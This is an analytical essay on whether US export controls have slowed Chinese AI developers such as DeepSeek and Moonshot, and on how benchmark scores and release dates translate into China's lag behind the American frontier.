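In the leaked minutes, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The remark is close to an admission, but it leaves unclear which chips he meant, how many there were and whether DeepSeek used them for V4.

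McGuire cites officials' assertions about V4 but no published finding. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the US has flagged DeepSeek as a national security risk but held off adding it to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The lack of a penalty therefore shows little about whether the allegations are true.

Some of the best-documented cases involve companies other than DeepSeek. CBS News and the research group C4ADS found that an Nvidia partner owned by a Shenzhen company had agreed to lease 300 servers with the latest chips to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that smuggled Nvidia chips make up 22% of China's AI computing and rented foreign chips another 24%.

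### Whether the controls had failed or barely begun

When the first controls came in, some experts thought the US led by three years or more (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). A little over two years later, DeepSeek trained a near-frontier model on a chip that Nvidia had redesigned to get around those controls. Yasir Atalan of CSIS wrote that the release ran "contrary to what export controls promised". He argued that companies cut off from the best chips would find their own ways to innovate, and that narrower restrictions should replace blanket ones.

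Sanderson and colleagues drew a similar lesson from V3, that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't prevent gains from better algorithms. They expect controls to have more effect on methods that need scale, such as mixture of experts. But the scale that mixture of experts needs is small by current standards. Its gains are largest above 10²³ FLOP, which V3's cluster could perform in a day and a half. The US would have had to deny DeepSeek even a few thousand chips to keep it from benefiting from the method.

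People who think the controls had barely begun to work point to the timing. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on chips that had probably reached China by October 2023, and a ban on sales doesn't remove chips already sold. Patel and colleagues called the "lag in export controls" the key to how DeepSeek built such a large cluster. Amodei went further, arguing that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought they could stop it from getting a million, because a purchase of that size would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide.

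On this view, V3 was too small to test the controls. Their effect should grow as frontier models need more chips than anyone can smuggle. A shortage would first limit how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve, which benchmark scores don't measure. Atalan wanted narrower controls but partly agreed, expecting inference to become China's bottleneck.

In July 2024 Liang complained that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans and had never been money. This is good evidence that the controls were already a nuisance before V3, but it doesn't show how much they slowed DeepSeek down. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him telling investors in May 2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". By July DeepSeek had completed its first outside funding round, at a valuation of about $52 billion. A company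 that needs outside investors has some shortage of money too, so "resources" in 2026 can't mean only chips that Washington wouldn't let it buy.

If better methods could make up for missing chips, DeepSeek should have kept releasing strong models without much trouble, whereas delays and shortages should have followed R1 if the controls were just slow to take effect.

### R2 and the attempt to train on Huawei chips

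R1's successor, R2, was delayed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release it that May. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, but technical problems persisted even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. One of the newspaper's sources also blamed slow data labelling. McGuire counts V4, which came out 15 months after R1, as DeepSeek's first model with a new architecture since R1.

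The R2 episode is strong evidence that Huawei's chips couldn't yet replace Nvidia's for training, but weaker evidence that US controls caused the delay. DeepSeek still had the H800s it had used to train R1, so it lost the time by trying Huawei's chips at Beijing's urging. Without the controls, though, Beijing might have had less reason to press DeepSeek to switch.

Huawei had a larger role in V4, though how much larger is unclear. DeepSeek optimised the model to run on Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei never specified which stage. The stage matters because pre-training took nearly all of V3's GPU-hours.

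In June 2026 the Shenzhen government claimed that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the largest version of V4, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). If true, this shows that Ascends can post-train a very large model, but the team started from one that DeepSeek had already trained.

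The next test is V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources on 3 November. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the Ascend 950 to be the main training chip. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, cites people who said training had already started. They thought a model trained mainly on Huawei hardware would show that Chinese chips could train frontier models.

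Liang estimated that four Ascend 950s equal one current Nvidia chip, but OKdiario notes that he didn't explain the comparison or specify a task. Published peak speeds give a similar ratio, since Huawei lists about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the 950 and Nvidia about 4,500 trillion for its B200, a Blackwell chip. At those speeds, an Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, which fits a practitioner's description of Huawei's chips as "less than H100" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Practitioners in that report also put Huawei about two generations behind, and the report adds that adapting models to domestic chips takes up engineers' time.

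The minutes show that DeepSeek has far fewer chips than its ambitions require. Liang described a model with 800 billion active parameters, about 22 times as many as V3, and calculated that training it would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s. By his ratio, those equal 4,000 Blackwells, and 20,000 H-generation chips add at most about 9,000 more. DeepSeek would have about a quarter of what he wanted, even if it used all its chips to train this model.

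### Shortages after V4

V4's release supports the prediction that a chip shortage would affect users. McGuire writes that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro, the larger version, to most customers. The model was cheaper than comparable American ones, but the lower price was of little use to customers who couldn't get access.

The shortage continued into autumn. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, and people familiar with its operations told the Wall Street Journal that it was moving computing power to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of shortages. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model.

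Rationing alone is weak evidence that the controls are working, because any popular product can outgrow its maker's supply of chips. The engineers' accounts are stronger evidence, since the prediction was about experiments as well as users. DeepSeek nevertheless judged V4 only three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning (*DeepSeek-V4* (2026)). The controls seem to have made it harder for DeepSeek to stay close and limited what it could sell, without stopping it from building a strong model. If officials are right about the smuggled Blackwells, weak enforcement also partly explains V4's short lag.

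### Whether tighter controls could open a lead of years

McGuire credits US limits on China's access to computing power with helping to produce a US lead of about seven months, and he thinks better enforcement would achieve much more. He argues that Washington could open a lead "measured in years, not months" if it fully closed off China's access to American AI chips, models and chipmaking tools.

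A rough calculation suggests that chips alone might not be enough. The earlier formula for a follower's budget also works for a follower that keeps only a share *s* of its computing. With *g* again the yearly fall in cost,

*added lead = log(1 / s) / log g* years.

The Institute for Progress attributes 46% of China's AI computing to smuggling and foreign rentals. With *g* at Amodei's fourfold rate, cutting off both sources would add a little over five months to the US lead, extending it from seven months to about a year. Controls would have to remove about 86% of Chinese developers' computing to extend the lead to two years.

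This may underestimate the effect on the companies that matter most. The institute's shares describe China as a whole, while the Asia Society report found that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through foreign partners. A developer that trains almost entirely on rented Blackwells could lose far more than 46%. The calculation also leaves out distillation and any further growth in American computing, and McGuire could cite both. But he assumes that the controls produced the seven-month lead. China's longest measured lag, the 14 months it took to surpass GPT-4, began in March 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s.

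Early signs suggest that the November 2026 rule will cause delays of months rather than years. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI might have to postpone its GLM-5.5 model from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tencent's president said the company's next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. However, companies had only just lost access and might still find other sources.

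Opponents of tighter controls argue that the restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the controls would slow Chinese AI companies but were "great news" for chipmakers, which now had the whole domestic market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the US should keep China dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls reply that Beijing had already decided to become self-sufficient, so selling China chips would not keep it dependent for long.

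The objection is plausible in the long run, but its importance depends on how soon Chinese chips improve. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. Triolo thought supply from Chinese chipmakers could start to improve as early as 2027, after four years of work on replacements for the tools the US had cut off.

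Production plans are consistent with Amodei's view for now. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, enough for fewer than four clusters of the size Liang wanted for one model. Factory capacity may not be the main limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. A die is the silicon that does the computing, and a finished AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory, as Epoch AI explains. If V5 performs well after training mainly on Ascends, the substitution will have begun well within Amodei's critical period. If DeepSeek has to return to Nvidia chips, as it did with R2, it will face much stricter rules on getting them.

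## How the gap has moved since R1

When R1 came out, it was about three points below the best American model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By December 2025 the best Chinese model was almost nine points below, and China's lag had grown to seven and a half months. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months, and one projection reaches nine. The gap moved during the year, but much of the spread in these estimates comes from people measuring different things.

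### The gap reopens in 2025

The table compares the two countries' best models on three dates, using Epoch AI's scores. As before, each lag is measured from the release of the first American model that scored more than a point higher than China's best.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1: 139.3 | o1: 142.3 | 3.0 points | 1.1–1.5 months |
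| 28 May 2025 | R1, updated version: 141.8 | o3: 146.8 | 5.0 points | About 2 months |
| 1 December 2025 | Qwen3-Max: 145.3 | Gemini 3 Pro: 154.0 | 8.7 points | 7.5 months |

Chinese developers came close to the American record again between the last two dates. In July Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.26, about two points below Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released two weeks earlier. After that the Chinese record hardly rose for four months, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the American record to 154 in November.

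The December lag was 7.5 months. On 1 December the highest Chinese score was 145.28, from Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model released in September. DeepSeek released V3.2 that same day, but it scored only 144.60. With the one-point allowance, an American model had to beat 146.28. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, fell short at 144.03. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.76 and came out on 16 April, 229 days before 1 December. The lag is the same without the allowance, because o3 scored higher than Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower.

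If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, though, it would have counted as o3's equal, and the lag would have been measured from a later American model. Its score of 145.3 has a wide confidence interval, from 139.8 to 153.2. But three other Chinese models from the second half of 2025, made by Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored within 0.7 points of it, so 145.3 is probably about right for China's best model.

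The difference in points offers a check. In September 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which gives

*lag in months ≈ 12 × difference in points / 14*.

This measure also gives a lag of 7.5 months for December 2025. For R1 it gives 2.5 months, within the one-to-four-month range found earlier. By this measure, China's lag tripled in a little over ten months.

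US government tests from that autumn also found Chinese models behind. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and others tested qualities such as resistance to malicious instructions. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

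CAISI did not convert these results into months, and the results are a better guide to DeepSeek than to Chinese AI as a whole. On Epoch AI's index, V3.1 scored almost seven points below Alibaba's July model, which CAISI left out. In November CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

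The widening fits Dario Amodei's prediction that labs would match each other quickly only while reasoning training was cheap. Spending on that stage did rise. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing grew from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. But higher American spending is only one possible cause. DeepSeek was also losing time trying to train R2 on Huawei chips. Four months without a new Chinese record is also a short period from which to infer a trend.

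### How CAISI scored V4

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI found that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, 260 days before V4.

CAISI combined its benchmarks with a method from exam design called item response theory, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance *p* that the model solves the task satisfies

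*p / (1 − p) = exp(θ − δ)*.

The left side is the odds of success, the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that 200 points multiply the odds by three. For two models whose scores differ by *D* points,

*ratio of their odds = 3^(D / 200)*.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it three times V4's odds and a 75% chance on the same task.

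The margins of error are small. CAISI scores V4 at 800, plus or minus 28. If GPT-5 is also near 800, the American frontier rose by more than 50 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points amount to about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks matters much more, as the scores on individual tests show.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: cyberattack puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
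| PortBench: translating programs into other languages | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience: olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025: contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024: contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
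| SMT 2025: contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 is level with or ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind it in cyber and abstract reasoning. A method that gives each model a single ability can't represent this, because it assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every task. The overall score therefore depends on how CAISI weights the subjects. CAISI counted its five domains equally, but only one of the nine tests it ran on V4 covers cyber and only one covers abstract reasoning, so those two tests probably carried about two-fifths of the weight. Someone who mainly wants a model for mathematics would find V4's lag much shorter than eight months.

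DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months in V4's technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison. On standard reasoning benchmarks, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro when it used more reasoning tokens, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 came out 134 days before V4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro 157 days before, so counting from the releases of the models V4 beat gives a gap of four to five months.

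DeepSeek acknowledged a larger gap than its own benchmark results suggested. CAISI thought those results, taken at face value, put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a review from the week of the release, judged that the model was even further behind than DeepSeek admitted.

### Estimates from weeks to nine months

Most other estimates from the first half of 2026 are for open-weight models from any country. They are a fair substitute for estimates of the Chinese gap, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and Epoch AI notes that the open-weight and Chinese gaps are similar.

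Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, up from three months in a similar analysis from October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's figures show the gap widening and AISI's show it narrowing, although AISI's cover only cyber skills.

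AISI's figures are also not far from CAISI's eight months, even though cyber is one of V4's weakest subjects in CAISI's results. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the lag of open models at five to seven months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, using other organisations' data on general ability.

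In July some estimates dropped to weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the 16th, and only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both in a front-end coding test, and that American companies and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. After K3 and a new Alibaba model, Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind.

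The figure of weeks is correct by one way of counting. K3 outscored Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until Fable 5 replaced it in June. If Fable 5 was the first American model to pass K3's level, K3 came out two to six weeks after it. R1's lag of 34 to 46 days behind o1 is counted the same way.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall, and his best guess was six. He thought Moonshot was closer in post-training than in pre-training and that K3's benchmark scores overstated its abilities. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3's cyber skills significantly below those of the most recent frontier models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that newer models had pushed K3 from third place to ninth on the Intelligence Index by mid-September.

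The autumn's estimates differed on whether the gap was narrowing or widening. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October analysis by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors. He found that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% on LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

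Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility that restrictions on chips and distillation could lead to a lag of up to nine months. For models already released, Ahmed cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours on 1 December, put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

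| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, quoted by Willison | April | V4 Pro, reasoning benchmarks | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | May | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 months on average |
| Strait, quoted by Figueiredo | June | Open and leading models | 5–7 months |
| AISI | July | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
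| Chow | July | China's best after Kimi K3 | Weeks |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | July | Kimi K3, overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Lea, in The Business Times | October | V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% |
| Epoch AI, cited by Ahmed | November | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Ahmed | November | Projection under new restrictions | Up to 9 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

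### Why a small percentage can be a long lag

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, 2.3 points below Anthropic's best model, which scored 83.4. Its score was about 3% lower, but it lost 14% more points to errors (18.9 compared with 16.6). Neither percentage measures the lead in time, which depends on when an American model first scored 81.1.

Percentage gaps also shrink as a test gets easier for both models, even if neither gains on the other. The size of this effect can be calculated with CAISI's formula. In each row below, the stronger model's odds of success are 12.5 times the weaker one's, the same ratio as between GPT-5.5 and V4.

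| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

V4's results show the same effect. In contest mathematics, where every model in CAISI's comparison scored 90% or more, GPT-5.5 led V4 by at most three points. On PortBench, where V4 solved fewer than half the tasks, GPT-5.5 led by 34 points.

This ceiling effect can't account for all of the narrowing on LiveBench. If the leading American model scored at least 60 when the gap was 15%, its odds of success were at least 1.4 times as high as the best Chinese model's. By October the ratio was less than 1.2. Treating an average score as the chance of success on a typical question is crude, but the change is large enough to show that DeepSeek had gained ground on the skills LiveBench tests. Even so, Lea found only three Chinese models in LiveBench's top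 15 and warned that such rankings shift.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also expressed the gap in percentages and concluded that it had "effectively closed", according to Tech Jack Solutions. That is compatible with a lag of several months. If two models solve 97% and 99% of a test, it is reasonable to call them equal on it, but the test is too easy to measure how much harder a task the better model could do.

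A change in the test can make the gap grow just as suddenly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August the Intelligence Index had GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60 and Anthropic's Opus 5 at 63, a gap of 5%. Artificial Analysis then changed its method. By November the scores that Ahmed compares were 47 for China and 65 for the United States, a gap of 28%. Better American models released in the meantime can't fully explain the wider gap, because the Chinese score also fell by 13 points and released models don't get worse.

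Lags in months can also mislead, because they tend to look short just after a big American release. Edwards and Emberson found that open models trailed by four months on average but also by eight ECI points, which take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The two numbers can differ this much because the top American score rises in jumps. Suppose a Chinese model equals the American leader, and the next day an American company releases a model that is eight points better. The gap is now eight points, but by Epoch AI's rule for comparing the two countries, the lag is zero and grows by only one day at a time.

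The gap was about eight points in early 2026, close to the 8.7 points of December 2025, so the apparent drop from seven and a half months to four may mostly reflect when American companies released their models. The comparison isn't exact, because one figure is for Chinese models and the other for open-weight models, and Epoch AI adjusts its scores from one edition to the next.

### Who chose the test

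DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and CAISI's estimate of eight are for the same model in the same month. They differ mainly in the benchmarks used. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and V4 did worst on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which DeepSeek's report left out. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those three because V4 did badly on them.

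CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used, as held-out tests. Comparing PortBench with SWE-bench Verified is especially useful because both cover software. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, whose questions are public, and by 16 points on PortBench. One would expect a wider gap on the held-out test if DeepSeek had trained V4 on the public test or on very similar tasks.

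The evidence for that explanation is limited. The two software tests involve different work, and V4's scores on them are far enough apart that the difference could come from difficulty alone. V4's largest deficit, 39 points behind GPT-5.5, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's training platform and does not list as held-out. V4 may simply be weaker at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions, as R1 was.

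Training towards benchmarks is also common in both countries. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says it is standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine but says the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. If everyone trains this way, public scores are too high on both sides, and they misstate the gap only if Chinese companies gain more from the practice. The earlier finding that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones suggests that open-weight developers do gain more. CAISI's estimate of eight months is likewise almost twice the midpoint of DeepSeek's range.

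Kimi K3's results show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Those results suggest that K3 was slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's best models, but the two governments' cyber tests, which Moonshot did not choose, put K3 well behind.

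The evaluators also have interests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls. When CAISI published its September 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady one.

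Two details make it less likely that CAISI tilted the results. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. It also reported results that favoured DeepSeek. In May 2026 it found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September 2025 it had found an American model 35% cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. Lutnick's statement goes further than the test results, so the scores are a better guide than the department's account of them.

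Other sources have interests too. Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, whose new model was one of the two behind the claim that the lead had shrunk to weeks. 80,000 Hours supports slowing AI development and argues that the United States has room to do so because China depends on American chips. A lag of only weeks would weaken that argument. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to claim that V4 matched the frontier, so its admission of a lag of three months or more is fairly credible as a minimum.

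### R1's place in the series

The gap was at a low point when R1 was released. On the ECI, China was closer to the US in January 2025 than in December, when its lag of 7.5 months was slightly longer than the seven-month average since 2023. The late-2026 figures, around six and a half months, are also close to that average. The series therefore shows no sign that R1 moved China permanently closer.

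Kimi K3 followed a similar pattern in 2026. It was weeks behind the best American models by one estimate, but two months later it ranked ninth. Its lag, like R1's, looked short partly because people measured it just after the release.

The gap narrowed lastingly before R1. All the estimates for 2026 are well below the 14 months that China needed to surpass GPT-4, and even the projection for the new restrictions reaches only nine months. The public estimates quoted earlier also fell most during 2024, before DeepSeek released V3.

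The gap may have narrowed since R1 in ways that these numbers don't measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. R1's lag was short in mathematics but much longer on METR's tasks, so a Chinese model six months behind on practical work in 2026 may be a greater achievement than R1 was. AISI's measurements support this for cyber skills, where the lag fell by two to three months. CAISI's measurements don't support it, because V4 did worst on practical tasks and abstract puzzles.

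Qian thinks the past year's evaluations consistently show China months behind, and that many people who describe China as catching up are still reacting to the shock of R1. That view is fair for general ability, but it doesn't easily account for a result like LiveBench, where the best Chinese model narrowed the gap during 2026.

The gap may widen again in 2027. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. Longer intervals would raise the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last one. Between releases the lag grows by a day each day, so

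*average lag = lag at release + interval / 2*.

If a new model arrives every six months and is 3.5 months behind at its release, the average lag is 6.5 months. With a year between releases, the average is 9.5 months, slightly more than the projected nine. This calculation assumes that all of China's frontier models come from one company. Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai could release a better model in between, in which case the average would rise less.

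Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation would slow the post-training of intermediate models, and so affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing would. He expected the limits on computing to matter more for pre-training new flagships. If he is right, the lag could grow a little in early 2027 and more later in the year.

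80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, given that the United States has roughly 16 times as much. It says distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. These numbers are consistent, since fourfold is half of sixteenfold on a logarithmic scale. But they imply that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a sixteenfold disadvantage would put China two years behind. The 13-month estimate is therefore a very uncertain guide to what would happen if distillation stopped.

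### Unreleased models and faster research

All these lags are based on release dates, although companies use their own models before they sell them. Counting from OpenAI's announcement of o3 instead of its release lengthens China's lag on 1 December 2025 from 7.5 months to 11.4 months.

The same objection comes up about 2026 in a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*. One participant put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53. Another replied that Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and that this alone made the true gap about six months.

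The reply mixes up how long K2.6 took to match Opus 4.6 with how far ahead the best American model was. Mythos's existence doesn't change the time K2.6 took, because K2.6 did not match Mythos. It does mean that the best American model was further ahead than the public could see. When a Chinese company eventually matches Mythos, measuring the lag from Mythos's release will leave out the time when only Anthropic had it.

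Chinese companies hold models back as well, though the known delays are shorter. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after the model went on sale, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyber capabilities. A measure that counts only open-weight releases would add these delays to China's lag.

A month of lead may also represent more progress than it used to. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, "but the months are denser now". In Epoch AI's trends, models without reasoning training improved by six points a year, while the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview. The 14 months that China needed to surpass GPT-4 correspond to seven points at the old rate, while a lag of seven months corresponds to eight at the new one. By this rough calculation, the difference in ability hasn't shrunk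 since early 2024, even though China's lag in months has halved.

Progress could get faster still if AI speeds up AI research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have said their models already accelerate their research and development. If that doubled the American rate to 28 points a year, a six-month lag would equal 14 points instead of seven. A company with a better model for research would also improve faster than one using a model from six months earlier, so the gap could grow even if chips and spending stayed the same.

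That argument is weaker if the follower speeds up too. Chinese developers can use their own models for research, and those models are only months behind. If both sides worked twice as fast, progress that used to take six months would take three, so a six-month lag should shrink to three. If it stayed at six, China would be losing ground. No published measurement separates these effects, and the companies that report faster research are describing their own products.

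In a commercial or military contest, the gap in points matters more because it measures the difference in ability at a given moment, and a lead of a fixed number of months becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Months matter more to someone worried about how soon a dangerous ability will spread. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as capable as Mythos about six months after the American one, which would give governments that long to prepare, whatever the gap in points by then.
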